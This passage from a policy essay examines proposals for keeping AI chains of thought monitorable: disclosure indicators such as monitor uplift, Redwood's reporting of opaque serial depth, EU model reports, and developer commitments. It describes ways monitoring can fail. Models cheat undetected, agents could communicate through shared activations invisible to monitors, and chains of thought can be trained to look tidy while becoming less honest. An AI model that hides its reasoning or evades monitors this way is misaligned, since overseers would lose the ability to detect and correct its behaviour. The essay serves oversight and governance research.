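3. Detection, or the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor.
4. Uplift, or how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone.

For example, if a monitor catches 60% of cheating from a model's actions and 85% when it can also read the chain of thought, the uplift is 25 percentage points. Uplift can fall because the chain has become less useful or because monitoring actions has become more effective. Both happened in OpenAI's tests of Astra, so a company would need to publish both scores as well as the difference.

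The November version measures naturalness differently, scoring from 0 to 4 how easily people can follow the text. It also adds details of the architecture. Davies and Bearman explain that a looped model can still write a chain of thought while relying on it less, so seeing the chain might create a false sense of security. The new version also makes outside access an indicator. Qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, would check the architecture and rerun the tests on the original text.

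The researchers chose these indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each on how informative it was, how easily companies could report it, and how easily outsiders could verify it. They acknowledge that the scores are largely their own judgement. Architecture details scored lower than access to the model's chain of thought.

Their audit compares the indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three get full marks for uplift and partial marks for every other indicator. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, since at least one company has reported each indicator. This conclusion is a little generous, because partial reporting doesn't show that full reporting is practical, especially for architecture. The companies also use different tests and definitions, so readers can't rank the models by their results.

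Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) concentrates on design. Published a week after Astra's release, it makes three requests:

1. Companies should regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and have outsiders verify the figures.
2. They should share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts review it and run experiments of their own.
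3. They should publish a policy that says which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one of them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include research prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has spent heavily on it. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to risky architectures. An outsider could then see a change of direction long before the first product appeared.

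Neither proposal is binding or sets a minimum level of monitorability. Astra shows the limits of relying on reputation. OpenAI disclosed the decline and drew heavy criticism, including from Senator Chris Van Hollen, but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure may not be enough, but they expect disclosure to help others respond and to make it clearer when a company breaks with a norm. In terms of the payoff table, reporting can support a taboo or make a penalty possible, but it doesn't remove the gain from switching.

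### What governments could require

The European Union already has a reporting duty that could apply. According to TNW, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers the company's evaluations, its safety measures and external evaluators' findings. It must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work. OpenAI has signed the full code.

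TNW presents this as the official destination for the reporting that the 2025 position paper asked for, but it describes a duty to report on evaluations in general and mentions no required test of monitorability and no limit on architecture. It also points out that only inputs and outputs remain when reasoning no longer appears as text. The AI Office could learn little from five samples of an agent's actions about why the agent took them unless the company included the chain of thought. The deadline also comes late, because a developer has normally settled a model's architecture long before the model goes on sale.

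Reporting to a regulator has an advantage over reporting publicly, because a company can show a regulator information that it would never show its competitors. OpenAI already has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the EU's AI Act covers. An EU requirement to report hidden depth or the results of monitoring tests would add to an existing routine.

For Delaney and colleagues, the right remedy depends on how the monitorability tax, the burden of keeping models legible, compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is relatively small, voluntary commitments may be enough. If it is large, a government could require a monitorable chain of thought in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without one. An international agreement would be necessary if development might otherwise move abroad. Because nobody knows the size of the tax yet,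 they recommend that governments start building the means of verification now, so that governments can enforce whichever rule they later choose.

### What developers have adopted since September

Developers have made more progress on reporting and access than on limits. Davies and Bearman describe Google DeepMind's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which presents legibility in the form they propose and compares monitors with and without access to the chain of thought. The company found Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although the model's reasoning remained legible and showed no spontaneous attempts at concealment. Google DeepMind also says it may give outsiders original chains of thought when a specific safety question justifies it.

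Anthropic wrote on 15 October that it would "generally seek" to share information about architecture with external evaluators when it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information carries a high risk of accidental leaks. This approach to sharing goes somewhat further than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which excluded architectures, but Anthropic would still decide what is relevant.

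In a 9 October statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It also endorsed an industry-wide commitment on monitorability but didn't make one. Its November study supplies some of the evidence on architecture and training that Redwood asked for. The nearest thing to a limit is still in Astra's system card, which doesn't define it, so outsiders can't check it and OpenAI could claim to respect it after almost any decline in monitorability.

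Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a more general reason for caution about outside checking, since on this view even evaluators with good access could spend their time judging vague statements.

### Trade secrets

Architecture is among the things developers guard most closely, so a proposal that required full disclosure would probably fail. Redwood suggests that a company publish its model's depth only relative to that of an open model. Inspectors would not have to see the design. They could interview employees, and staff could tell them in confidence if the company's figures were false. Redwood admits that this would still reveal some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it.

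The weak point of interviews is that employees may not speak openly. The three dismissed researchers say their treatment has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, an engineer who has to tell an inspector that the company's depth figure is wrong now has more reason to worry. Interviews would be more convincing if companies first agreed in writing what staff may tell evaluators, as the open letter asks.

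Davies and Bearman would give access only to qualified outsiders, because competitors could train on the original chains of thought, which also sometimes contain dangerous information. As a precedent, they cite a METR pilot study in which developers shared internal models and their original chains of thought under agreed terms. Restricting access protects text better than architecture, because a single leaked sentence can give away an architectural idea.

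### Meeting the definition and missing the purpose

A developer could also comply with a disclosure request while leaving some of its model's hidden calculations unreported. For example, if a looped model shared storage between loops, a figure for depth per token could miss hidden calculations that continue into the next token. Redwood acknowledges that agents could communicate without text by exchanging parts of their stored activations, with only a slight increase in depth. It therefore asks companies to describe separately how their agents communicate and whether they store shared memories as activations.

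Under Redwood's second safeguard, a company would test how much a new architecture improves the model without a chain of thought, compared with how much it improves the model overall. If every 2 points of overall improvement had previously come with 1 point of improvement without a chain, a design that added 4 points overall but 5 without a chain would stand out, however the company had counted its depth. This test is harder to get around than a definition of depth, provided that the company makes a real effort to train the model to score well on it.

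Companies can game text-based indicators in a different way. If customers and regulators judge a company by its legibility score, it has a reason to train its models to write tidy chains of thought, which can make them less honest. For much the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought. Davies and Bearman reply that a company that gamed one indicator would probably do badly on another. For example, clean text combined with a high rate of undetected cheating would look suspicious.

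They also avoid prescribing particular tests, partly to make gaming harder. This was the main advice of about ten experts they consulted. But they also want to compare companies, which is harder when each can choose the test that suits it. A reasonable compromise would be a common set of public tests plus some that only the evaluators know. The test suite that Guan and colleagues released in April could supply the public part.

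No definition of architecture covers models that write out less of their reasoning simply because they are more capable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Korbak, while still at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. If he was right, a company could keep every promise about loops and still lose most of its ability to monitor its models. Redwood's second request and the indicators would at least reveal that loss.

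### A loop count that can rise later

A company might report a model with two loops and later run it with six. If the whole network loops, its depth triples without new training. The Frontier Model Forum's preference contains no number, so a developer could add loops one at a time without clearly going against it.

Redwood's reports would include the greatest depth among near-frontier models in significant use, which should eventually reveal the change. But with a report only every six months, a company could run the deeper version for most of that time before anyone outside knew. Redwood also suggests an additional review when a new architecture or training method greatly increases depth, or when a company finds a qualitatively new way of scaling it, but changing a setting on a finished model may not count as any of these. Davies and Bearman recommend reporting every quarter or with each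 release, which would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

A standard could instead require companies to declare the maximum number of loops they will allow for each model, and to notify evaluators before raising it. The model would have to pass the evaluators' tests at that maximum, which would also discourage companies from declaring more loops than they need.

### Developers outside the agreement

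Kokotajlo's worry that others might go further applies to any voluntary scheme. Davies and Bearman focus on American developers, but ByteDance has already published a small looped model. A company that stays legible while an outsider goes opaque is in the worst position in the payoff table, with 5 units instead of 7.

Buyers could change that. If a government bought only monitorable models and this was worth 3 units to a legible developer, the developer would earn 8 and have no reason to follow the outsider. This works best where governments and cautious companies make up a large part of the market. It has little effect on a foreign developer with its own customers, which is why Delaney and colleagues consider international agreements. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls such an agreement difficult but not impossible if the United States and China both come to see monitoring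 as essential to safety.

The same post warns that a temporary agreement could be dangerous if it collapsed. After holding back for a few years, companies could apply all the computing power they had built up to the designs they had been avoiding. Capabilities might jump suddenly, just as people became unable to follow how the models reasoned. But those years would also give researchers time to study models whose reasoning they could still partly read, and to use them for safety research. The post leans toward preserving the chain of thought but doesn't reach a firm conclusion. The case for preserving it is stronger if researchers use the time to develop ways of reading activations, since companies would then have another way to follow models' reasoning when they left the agreement.
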